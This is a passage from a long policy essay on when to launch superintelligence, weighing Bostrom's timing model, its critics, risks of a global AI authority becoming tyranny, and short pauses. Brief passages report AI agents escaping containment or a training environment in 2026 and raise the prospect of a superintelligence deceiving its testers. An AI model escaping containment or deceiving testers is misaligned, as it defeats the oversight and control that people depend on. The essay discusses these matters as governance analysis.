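One commenter on LessWrong objected that the launch would never come, because if the model recommends a delay of three years and someone runs it again a year later, it will recommend three years again. This is a mistake. The risk will have fallen during that year, so the second calculation gives a delay of two years. A real government might keep postponing the launch, but for political reasons that are not in the formula.

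### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds other things people care about. The table gives the delays he finds best when safety improves by 10% a year. Each row adds an assumption to the one above.

| Assumptions | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
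| Life after the launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year of life adds less than the one before | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting, which means giving less weight to later years, makes people more cautious because most of the gain lies centuries away. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth only about 33 years today, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never gamble therefore falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure depends on people today valuing a year of life in the thirty-first century as much as next year.

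If superintelligence also made life better, people would lose something by waiting even if they survived the wait, which favours an earlier launch. But with the discount and safety progress in the table, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at once if the risk were above about 34%, because waiting would raise people's chance of reaching that life.

The last row accounts for most people's reluctance to risk their remaining life for an even chance of doubling it. Bostrom estimates how strong this reluctance is from studies in health economics. Including it lengthens the delays by a year or two, but people would still launch at a risk of roughly 20%.

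### The death rate in the model

All of these results depend on how many people die during the wait. Bostrom's model uses an annual death rate of 1/40, which is more than three times the real rate. In a world of 8.2 billion people, 1/40 would mean about 205 million deaths a year, or 560,000 a day. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the population.

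The two figures differ because deaths come mostly in old age. A typical person with 40 years left is very unlikely to die this year and will probably still be alive in two decades. Bostrom uses a constant death rate, which moves many deaths from the distant future into the years spent waiting for a safer launch.

Bostrom does not make this calculation, but it needs only his formula and the real death rate (*m*<sub>0</sub> = 0.76%). At that rate, the highest risk at which people should launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%. If the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, the best delay grows from eight months to about 11 years. If the risk is instead 50% today, the best delay grows from 9 years to 20.

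A simple count of lives supports the same conclusion. Waiting 11 years would lower the risk of extinction from 20% to about 6%, which would save 1.1 billion lives on average, while about 700 million people would die of ordinary causes during the wait. At Bostrom's rate, about 2 billion would die, and the wait would not be worth it.

The 11 years are a slight overestimate because they assume a constant death rate of 0.76%. The rate among people alive today will rise as they age, and at a constant 0.76% they would live another 130 years on average. But the best launch date depends only on the death rate around that date. If the rate had risen to 1% by then, the delay would be a little under nine years. So roughly a decade is a fair estimate for the case where Bostrom's table gives eight months.

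Bostrom acknowledges that he holds the death rate constant. In later versions of the model, he lets it change once superintelligence becomes technically possible, either doubling to 1/20 or falling to 1/1,400. But he starts from 1/40 each time and never reconciles that rate with the 170,000 deaths a day.

The correction matters less if superintelligence would make life much better. With the 3% discount and a life twice as good, using the real death rate raises the delay in the 20% case from zero to a little over two years. But the case for hurrying then rests mostly on impatience for a better life, and much less on how many people are dying.

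### Who would gain from an early launch

Individuals differ widely from the average. By the same formula, someone with a 6% chance of dying this year should want to launch as soon as the risk falls to about 36%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring, so the prospect of a longer life gives that person no reason to hurry for many years. Poor or miserable people also have less to lose than comfortable people.

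Many philosophers and economists think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this principle, called prioritarianism, favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from one. He points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

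This conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is a misfortune to die before about 70, but years beyond that add little. The young would then deserve priority, because a failed launch could deny them the normal lifespan that the old have already had. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age seems to have little value only because it now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

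The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to gain more years themselves. Bostrom accepts that grandparents may want to wait for the sake of the young. He replies that young people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents, and thinks the two wishes roughly cancel out. This conclusion seems hasty, because a grandchild who dies in a failed launch loses far more years than a grandparent who dies during a delay.

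### Why Bostrom favours a pause at the end

Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until superintelligence is technically possible, then perhaps pause before putting it to full use, because researchers can learn more from the finished system than from its weaker predecessors. They can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use its abilities to help with safety research.

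In one of his scenarios, the technology is five years away and safety improves by 10% a year until it arrives. Research then speeds up, removing about 30% of the remaining risk in the first 3.6 months and a quarter of what is left in the following year. Progress then returns to 10% a year for five years before becoming very slow. The best pause lasts 3.6 months if a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and 1.3 years if it would carry a 50% risk.

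The figures of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur in Bostrom's results because he assumes that the bursts of progress end at those points. Had he assumed that the first burst lasted two years, many of the best pauses would have been longer. The general lesson that people should wait when waiting achieves most is more useful than these exact durations.

In this model, governments and companies would often speed up the technology's arrival if they could. In the scenario above, with a 20% risk today, they would launch 3.7 years earlier than otherwise, even after the pause. Bostrom also models safety tests, and finds that launching soon if a system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing works better than fixing a date in advance.

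This is almost the opposite of MIRI's plan, which would stop development well before anyone could build a superintelligence. The disagreement is about whether people could safely study one. If it can deceive its testers or escape, the last months before launch may be the most dangerous. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment with far less ability than the systems Bostrom has in mind. Someone would also need the power to impose the pause while rivals were close behind. Bostrom compares several ways of doing so, and worries that an international prohibition might become permanent.

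### What people want besides a long life

The researcher Jan Kulveit objected on LessWrong that ordinary people want more than healthy years. He argued that they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that many want to live in a world they can understand. He complained that Bostrom's calculation has a planner decide on everyone's behalf and leaves out their wishes, whereas the patient in the surgery analogy chooses whether to have the operation. He expected people to quote the paper as a vague argument for acceleration despite its disclaimers.

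Bostrom agreed that this might happen. He said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his view all things considered. He sees it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories each have some votes, and thinks it useful to work out what each implies. He would consider the wish for humanity to survive in a separate analysis of existential risk.

That answer is not quite satisfactory, because the wish belongs to people who exist now. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made this point in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that voters and governments care little about people in the distant future and often leave them large debts. Habryka agreed that they care less about future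 people, but said that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive dies happy. Habryka's argument is stronger, because a government that leaves debts to future generations still expects those generations to exist.

Another commenter calculated how much a modest concern for the future would change the results. This person rebuilt Bostrom's basic model (and found a misprint in his table, where a delay of 14.3 years should be 31.4), then assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the case with a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and their wait would grow from eight months to 11 years. Every case in the basic table now called for a delay of at least four years, including those that had called for an immediate launch.

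The case for haste is fragile, because either using the real death rate or accepting a small sacrifice for the future is enough to lengthen the justified delay from months to about a decade. Neither change supports a halt lasting several generations, since nearly everyone it was meant to protect would die before it ended.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had earlier applied similar reasoning to humanity as a whole. In that model, waiting risks some other disaster destroying civilisation first, which is much less likely in any given year than an individual's death. Binder was surprised to find that deploying AGI could still be rational at a risk of a few percent. Selfish people who valued their own survival would accept a higher risk, so Binder worried that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk.

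### The 97% figure and the question of consent

Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could be either the chance that everyone dies or the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that, in the now-or-never model, a 97% chance of extinction is therefore no worse than a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous, but the commenter argued that the first may be even worse, because the survivors of the second could at least have children and rebuild.

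Bostrom answered that he had never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and the later models allow for other concerns. He also thought that killing people by lottery might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that the lottery would leave people with extremely unequal lives. These are good reasons to treat the two deals differently, but they do not address the point about rebuilding. The commenter added that the objection applies to the later models too, since launching at a substantial risk is often the best choice under them.

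Häggström's main complaint is about consent. He thinks that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He thinks unanimous consent is too much to ask, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He calls Bostrom's choice to consider only existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while publishing the arguments for them.

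Bostrom responded to Kulveit's similar point about the patient's choice. He said that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision whoever makes it, and that the people who decide will probably not be the ones with the best right to. This is realistic, but it does not justify imposing the risk. However, a halt would also bind people who never agreed to it, including dying patients who would rather accept the risk, and MIRI's draft agreement does not require a global vote either.

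### Other ways to live longer

The surgery analogy assumes that the patient has no other treatment. Several commenters thought Bostrom had been too quick to assume the same about ageing. If biologists learned to slow ageing without superintelligence, people could wait much longer to launch it. Bostrom agrees. If everyone became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time. He models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is.

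A commenter called quetzal_rainbow said that anyone willing to accept such high odds of death should be much keener on cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later. Like superintelligence, cryonics offers a chance of a very long life, but its failure kills nobody else. Bostrom replied that present methods have "at least a somewhat decent chance" of preserving people, but that hardly anyone signs up. He granted that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would be a good reason to delay superintelligence.

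The calculations also assume that everyone who survives a successful launch gains the 1,400 years. One commenter pointed out that if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received the treatment, average life expectancy would hardly change. Everyone else would then have taken the risk for almost no benefit. That is an extreme case, but medicines often take years to reach poor countries. Any such lag weakens the argument for hurrying, particularly the version that appeals to the interests of the poor.

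### Whether a delay harms anyone

Others, including Matthew Barnett of the company Mechanize, go further than Bostrom and hold that delay harms the living. A supporter of Bostrom's paper argued on LessWrong that a pause would do "grave harm" to billions of people, including the readers' own parents, by holding back medical progress. This supporter also rejected any moral theory in which everyone now alive counts for almost nothing compared with enormous numbers of possible future people.

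An opponent replied that a late cure is a forgone benefit, which is different from a harm. Nobody can sue a scientist for retiring a year before making a discovery. The supporter answered that someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head to prevent a life-saving operation has surely harmed the patient, and that a government that stops companies by force from developing cures would be doing the same.

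The gunman example is a good reply to the claim that a halt merely fails to help. A global AI regime would use force, and some people would probably die because of it. But few would blame the gunman if the surgeon's method had a substantial chance of killing everyone else in the hospital. The supporter accepted that the case for acceleration depends "in large part on the risk being low", and the two sides disagree most about how likely a catastrophe is.

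Bostrom's models also treat death as the worst result of a failed launch. A LessWrong user called cousin_it thought this a serious omission, because the powerful might align a superintelligence with their own wishes alone and use it to keep everyone else in servitude forever. Including that possibility would favour a longer wait. But it could also count against the regime that enforced the wait, if officials used their powers to the same end.

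## The case that a world authority could become a permanent tyranny

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom suggested that technology might one day force humanity to choose between ruin and much stronger surveillance and global government. Opponents of a world authority have to answer this argument. The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer reached a similar conclusion a year later and hoped that somebody would find a way out of it. Critics think that such an authority could itself become a catastrophe, and that nobody could then remove it.

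### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one mostly by luck, and a technology can't be uninvented.

Bostrom's main illustration is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and bombs turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. In the scenario he calls optimistic, a government bans nuclear physics, but students work out how to make a bomb. After explosions in a few cities, the government confiscates glass and batteries, raids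 homes and executes offenders on the spot.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. The present condition is semi-anarchic because states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when vital interests are at stake. A few people would also destroy civilisation if they could, even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

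The remedy depends on the danger, and if anyone could build a bomb that destroys a city, states would have to watch everybody closely enough to stop an attack in preparation. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which people wear cameras and microphones around their necks and software flags suspicious behaviour for officers to review. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of world output.

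Other dangers come from a few powerful states or companies with strong reasons to take a terrible risk. One of Bostrom's examples is a race to superintelligence, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless. To prevent this, states would need a reliable way to make and enforce agreements with one another, and watching ordinary citizens would do little to help. So his argument for watching everybody applies to AI only if small groups become able to build dangerous systems.

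Bostrom also doubts that governments could wait for a danger to appear before acquiring these powers. The superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades and never removed it. A surveillance system would take years to build, but a recipe for mass destruction could spread within days. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that a tool for "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. Despots could use it to prevent rebellion, or an intolerant majority could use it to control how everyone lives. He writes that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress".

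Bostrom gives no overall verdict, though some readers took the paper as a recommendation to build the Panopticon. He says the possibility of a black ball is one considerable reason to want stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, gives a shorter argument that leads to total surveillance. Technologies tend to become more powerful and cheaper to use, and people can use almost all of them to cause harm. If this continues, he argues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything, and among eight billion people somebody will want to.

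Huemer considers tight controls on the most dangerous technologies, but doubts that anyone could identify all of them, or the defences against them, in advance. He adds that destroying things usually costs less than protecting them. By his account, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets during the Cold War that if they built a missile defence, the United States would build more missiles. Huemer therefore turns to ending privacy, especially for government officials. He admits that he chose his title to attract clicks, and he does not defend concentration camps or censorship. The last item on his list of solutions is "a better alternative", which he leaves readers to fill in.

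One reader replied that the state has always been the best tool for a small group that wants to ruin whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but said this didn't solve the problem of how to stop crazy individuals. His prediction, however, extrapolates from a trend that has exceptions. For example, nuclear weapons are more than eighty years old, and no individual can build one yet.

### How totalitarian states have ended

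A world government would probably reduce the risks of nuclear war and pandemics, as the online essay *Singleton* points out, but a stable tyranny with mass surveillance would be an existential risk too. The economist Bryan Caplan examines that danger in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). He starts from the record of the twentieth century, when totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians. He argues that the main purpose of this brutality was to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants, and that rulers needed only a small fraction of it to keep power.

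In *What the Future Holds* (2005), a preview of the chapter on the blog Econlib, Caplan writes that the best thing he can say about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

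Caplan's argument starts with how earlier totalitarian regimes ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, but a world government would face none. The Soviet and Chinese systems softened when a new leader replaced a dictator. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan thinks this happened because news of life in freer countries gave the new leaders both the knowledge and the incentive to try something else.

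A totalitarian state that hides the outside world from its future leaders would fall dangerously behind its rivals, because leaders who know nothing of foreign ideas and methods cannot keep up. If it lets its future leaders learn about the world, some will lose faith in the system. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A world government would escape it because it would have no rivals to keep up with and no freer country for its officials to admire.

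Technology might also solve the problem of succession. A dictator who lived for centuries would not need a successor for a long time, and better surveillance would make a coup harder. In an extract on Econlib, Caplan suggests that a regime could use genetic tests to exclude people predisposed to sceptical thoughts, instead of searching for the thoughts themselves. 80,000 Hours adds that reliable lie detectors could help a regime remove everyone who was not a true believer.

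The argument is plausible but draws on very few cases, and North Korea fits it badly. The same family has ruled there since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son, next door to a much richer and freer South Korea. This suggests that a regime can solve succession without new technology, which makes Caplan's fear more credible. It also suggests that the example of free neighbours offers less protection than he thinks. A world government would still face other threats, such as quarrels between a dictator's heirs or the revolt of a whole continent.

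### The 5% estimate

Caplan gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. In the passage that Econlib reprinted, he admits the figure involves guesswork. If the risk of such a regime emerging were constant, it would be about 0.5% per century.

Caplan's 5% is an unconditional figure, so it allows for the possibility that no world government ever forms. Suppose the chance of one forming is one in four, and a world tyranny could arise in no other way. His figure would then imply a 20% chance of tyranny if the world did unite. People deciding whether to create a world government should care about this higher number.

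80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower than 5%, though it gives no figure of its own, because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be perpetual. It describes Caplan's figure as the risk of perpetual totalitarianism, but he was estimating the risk of a regime that lasts at least a thousand years. A tyranny that collapsed after 1,200 years would count for him but not for 80,000 Hours, so the two may disagree less than they seem to. 80,000 Hours also thinks that some increase in global cooperation is likely to be worth the risk.

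Caplan also makes the bolder claim that uniting the world against threats to humanity may be more dangerous than the threats themselves. He observes that fascists and communists both told people they faced a grave danger and had to make great sacrifices to overcome it. In one scenario he finds particularly scary, "overblown doomsday worries" become the rationale for a world government, which then turns totalitarian.

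People disagree about whether the worries are overblown. In 2008, Caplan wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause. He thought it unclear whether any of the others, including AI, endangered his readers more than air travel did. He also said that anyone who became fearful for the future after reading his own chapter was taking him too seriously. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or 10% could accept his whole account of how dictatorships end and still reject his conclusion.

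### No exit

Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, opposes world government because he values the freedom to leave. He made this argument in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (Somin, 2017) and later adapted it for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He favours open borders and calls nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world, so he is not defending national sovereignty for its own sake.

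Nobody could emigrate from a world government. Millions of people have escaped bad governments by moving to better ones, which Somin calls voting with their feet. A single ballot hardly ever decides an election, but someone who emigrates gets a different government, and so has more reason to learn about the alternatives than a voter does. Somin grants that a world government might let people move more freely between regions, but notes that many governments restrict movement even inside their own countries.

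He also thinks that governments behave better when they have to compete for workers and investment. Separate states can copy each other's successes, and people under oppressive rule can see that others live differently. The example of the West helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe. A world government would have no other states to learn from.

Elections might not make up for this. One vote almost never changes the result, so most people sensibly spend little time studying politics. American voters often cannot name the three branches of their own government, and under a world government they would also have to judge policies for Africa and China.

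The worst case is that the world government becomes a dictatorship. Somin supposes that a democratic world government has a 1% chance of doing so in any given year. Over a century, that gives a chance of about 63%, not the 37% he states, which is the chance that democracy survives (0.99<sup>100</sup>). But he picked the 1% only as an illustration, and at 0.1% a year the chance over a century would be about 10%. These figures also include dictatorships that people later overthrow. Somin guesses that even if a world government came into being, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be "far less than 50 percent".

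He adds that a world government might increase some of the dangers it was supposed to reduce. If it had the only nuclear weapons, no other power could deter it from using them on a rebellious city.

### Would a world government last?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is less sure that a bad world government would endure. In an early post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he agreed that it could preserve itself more easily without outside threats. But he argued that nations often hold together because they fear outsiders, so a world government would inspire less loyalty. He also expected it to promise more than it could deliver. He thought the first world government would probably end badly, with many people vowing "never again".

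Past dictators have used foreign enemies to justify their rule, and a world dictator would have to invent some other threat. This is a good objection to Caplan, who counts the lack of foreign enemies only as an advantage for the regime. There has never been a world government, so we can't tell from history which effect would be larger.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries more about a world government that works well. He invented futarchy, in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. It might make government competent enough to run the world, and in *Dangers of Competent Governance* he admits that it would lead to a lot more government if it succeeded. If a world government run this way aimed to last as long as possible and please its residents in the meantime, he thinks it might be very good at preventing rivals while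 humanity shrank "comfortably toward extinction". He has also worried that a world government might forbid settling space.

A government like this would resemble permanent relinquishment more than totalitarianism. It would not need prison camps, and a global AI regime could drift into it with much less coercion than Caplan's tyranny would require.

Caplan is also at George Mason, whose economics department Hanson describes as "famously libertarian". The three men's shared distrust of world government is therefore weaker evidence than the same view would be from people with different politics.

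### A protector that adds to the danger

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about technological progress, sets aside the value of liberty and argues that Bostrom's remedy, a global surveillance state, would fail even at preventing catastrophe. The state could protect humanity only if it stayed in power, so it would have reasons to crush dissent whatever its intentions. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself, and it would hold back harmless inventions because economic growth creates new groups that demand influence, as merchants and industrialists did in feudal Europe.

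Tabarrok also objects that a government with the power to solve a problem may not solve it. Governments could end wasteful farm subsidies, but keep them because small, organised groups benefit. A world government would have to resist much larger interests.

He would rather speed up progress, because he thinks most dangerous technologies have antidotes. Cheap vaccines and better masks, for example, could protect people from engineered viruses without any surveillance. If research moves faster, the antidote should follow the danger more quickly. One reader replied that people could discover both the virus and the vaccine and still die, since an attacker might need to release the virus only once, while the vaccine has to reach nearly everybody. That seems right, because faster research does not speed up factories or health services to the same degree.

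Tabarrok's doubts about government do not depend on his optimism about antidotes. When the same reader suggested that the world might need unusually strong surveillance only for a limited time, Tabarrok answered that this would work only if people had a reliable way to take the powers back. The same objection applies to any temporary regime over AI.

### Freezing early mistakes

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, fears bad institutions more than dictators. He thinks superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in September 2025, he said that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices limit later ones. Governments might prepare for rogue AI when the real problem turns out to be concentrated power, or limit the computing power used in training when they should be supervising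 companies. Interest groups might capture the regulator and use it to protect their jobs.

Early rules could also make the right solution harder to adopt. Ball thinks that open-source AI might keep a few enormous companies from dominating everyone else, and that regulation could suppress it. He grants that open-source AI might turn out to be terrible, but thinks nobody knows enough yet to decide. He does support some rules, such as those for transparency and whistleblower protection, because he thinks they would help in almost any future. He opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024 but backed its successor, SB 53, in 2025.

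Ball's worry was about regulation in general, but it applies with more force to a treaty, because a legislature can amend its own law while a treaty's members have to persuade each other. MIRI's draft requires consensus on its council, so either the United States or China could block a correction. But waiting to regulate can also cause lasting harm. Ball also worries about AI companies worth $50 trillion, and companies that large might be able to prevent governments from regulating them at all.

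He also accepts that some bad actors will get through. He says governments should combine several imperfect safeguards, because trying to be certain of stopping everyone leads to "massive government intrusion into private life". This is sensible advice for dangers that society can survive, but it does not answer MIRI's researchers, who think that a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal.

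### From an inspectorate to a tyranny

States could agree to limit AI and set up an inspectorate for chips and data centres without creating a world government. Several more things would have to happen before this arrangement became a permanent world tyranny, and the critics give arguments for some of them.

| What would have to happen | Who gives an argument for it |
|---|---|
| The inspectorate's powers spread from data centres to the whole population | Bostrom and Huemer think some technologies would require this; Caplan thinks fear would make people accept it |
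| It becomes able to overrule the most powerful states | Somin, by analogy with federal governments |
| A faction or an interest group captures it | Somin, Tabarrok and Ball; Bostrom acknowledges the danger |
| Its rulers persecute opponents everywhere | Somin and Tabarrok |
| Their rule survives revolts and the deaths of leaders | Caplan and Somin; Hanson doubts it unless the government is unusually competent |

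The weakest part of the argument is the claim that an international body could come to rule its own members. Somin argues that giving such bodies more power, or centralising them further, makes them more likely to become "a world state in all but name". He thinks a world government that did not call itself one might be even more dangerous than one that did, because voters would be slower to notice it. His evidence is that the central governments of federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, especially in crises.

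Those governments could raise taxes and armies from early on, but an inspectorate could do neither unless its members allowed it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites around the world and still has no army. Somin's own examples of successful cooperation are the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, and the World Trade Organization, which reduced trade barriers, and neither has grown into a government.

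Somin recommends agreements among a few major powers as the alternative to world government, and MIRI's draft agreement would begin as one between the United States and China. He reasons that each major power matters too much to the outcome to leave the work to the others. That holds for greenhouse gases, where small countries can cheat without ruining the result, but less well for superintelligence, where cheating by one small country might be enough to ruin it. This is why the draft provides for force against countries that never joined, which makes it more coercive than the agreements Somin recommends.

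The number of steps also matters, as it did for MIRI's argument about extinction. If each of the five developments in the table had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3%. At 30% each, it would be about 0.2%. These percentages are only illustrations, and a war or a terrible accident could bring about several of the developments at once.

A tyranny could also arise more directly, if a single country ran the regime. Bostrom notes that, as far as his hypothesis goes, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else would be sufficient. Such a country would already have an army and a secret police or something like it, so the inspectorate would not have to acquire them. Under MIRI's draft treaty, members would carry out any attacks with their own forces, and a government that came to dominate the council could use the treaty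 to keep every other country weak. The United States and China each have a strong reason to prevent this while they remain rivals, but that protection would disappear if one of them collapsed or the two decided to rule together.

### The reply that narrow powers are enough

Defenders of a treaty can say that the critics are describing a different proposal. Under MIRI's draft, countries would keep their own armies, courts and elections, and could leave after a year's notice. Bostrom similarly says that, under his argument, preventive policing would have to stop only acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, and global governance would have to settle only conflicts that could devastate civilisation.

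This answers much of Somin's argument about world government. People could still flee a dictator, and countries could still compete over taxes and learn from each other's schools and hospitals. But people would lose the right to exit in one respect, because they could not move abroad to get a treatment that only forbidden AI could develop.

Powers that officials receive for a narrow purpose can have other uses. Inspectors who count chips in a few hundred large buildings learn little about anyone's politics. If dangerous training became possible on ordinary computers, inspectors might have to monitor private homes, and a government could use the same equipment to find dissidents. Bostrom quotes a warning that cameras in every home, even if the police scrupulously obtained warrants for years, would be difficult to remove and too tempting for a bad government. So limiting the authority to a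 narrow purpose is a convincing safeguard against tyranny only as long as the dangerous work remains large and easy to find.

Bostrom suggests that the risk of abuse might be reduced by requiring several independent parties to give permission before a surveillance system could operate, and by showing officials only the information they need. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that works and resists abuse, but leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

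He also argues that a careful system set up in calm times might keep frightened governments from creating a worse one in a crisis. Somin describes fascist and communist movements that took power by exploiting crises, which supports this argument. If a serious AI disaster is likely, governments would do better to write the rules beforehand, while legislators still feel able to refuse some of the powers officials request.

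## The case for limited, temporary or divided controls

Some people who take the danger from superintelligence seriously do not want a halt lasting decades, or an authority strong enough to enforce one everywhere. They propose short pauses, better defences, a power shared by several states to stop dangerous projects, or limits that AI companies agree among themselves. These measures would preserve more of AI's benefits than a long halt, and most would concentrate less power, but their supporters accept a greater chance that somebody builds a dangerous system anyway.

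### Short pauses

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 15 million in 90 days. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a 90-day pause would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, since 0.2% of 8.2 billion people is about 16 million. By the same calculation, a twenty-year halt would have to lower the risk by about 15 percentage points.

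A short pause is therefore worthwhile if it noticeably improves safety. Bostrom, whose timing model supports a brief pause just before full deployment, thinks a lot depends on who imposes it.

The leading developer could pause alone. A company that is six months ahead can use some of those months for extra precautions and still finish first. This requires no inspectorate, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. If the evidence of danger is strong, the competitor might agree to stop too. But Bostrom finds it unclear who is ahead, and thinks any lead amounts to a few months. That might be enough for the shorter pauses that are optimal in his model, but not for those of a year or more.

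OpenAI has made pauses of this kind. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". So a leading company will sometimes stop after its own system has misbehaved, but it may be less willing to stop before an accident, or for long enough to fall behind its competitors.

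A national government could impose a longer moratorium. Bostrom worries that the government would exempt military work, which would move AI development to places with less public oversight and make a coup easier. The moratorium might also outlast its purpose. He thinks this is less likely if officials are responding to a technical problem than if a mass movement has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A government could instead permit any system that meets a safety standard. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory, but that the standard would be hard to write precisely enough.

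An international prohibition with good verification could close the military loophole and stop developers from moving abroad. But because it would leave nowhere for development to continue, it is also the kind of pause most likely to become permanent. With weak verification, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries.

Bostrom is more hopeful about a narrower agreement. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems came within reach, neither could pause alone without falling behind. But both countries could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

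There is little precedent for even this much inspection. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) points out that the great powers have never submitted to inspections as invasive as those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out in smaller countries. States would be especially reluctant where AI overlaps with cyber weapons, which lose most of their value once a rival knows about them. However, an inspector who checks that a building is idle learns much less than one who examines the programs running inside it. States would therefore have to reveal less under a short suspension than under a licensing system, although inspectors would still miss an undeclared data centre.

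A pause can also come too early. Bostrom warns that people may then decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Chips and algorithms may also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a sudden jump once it ends.

### Defences instead of prohibitions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that superintelligence will suddenly transform the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and slower still where mistakes can kill people. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain workers.

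If AI spreads this slowly, people have time to find and correct faults. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that nobody would let an AI run anything important until it had proved reliable in smaller tasks. To prevent misuse, they would put most defences at the points where attacks arrive. An AI model that drafts a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email provider can check the links and attachments.

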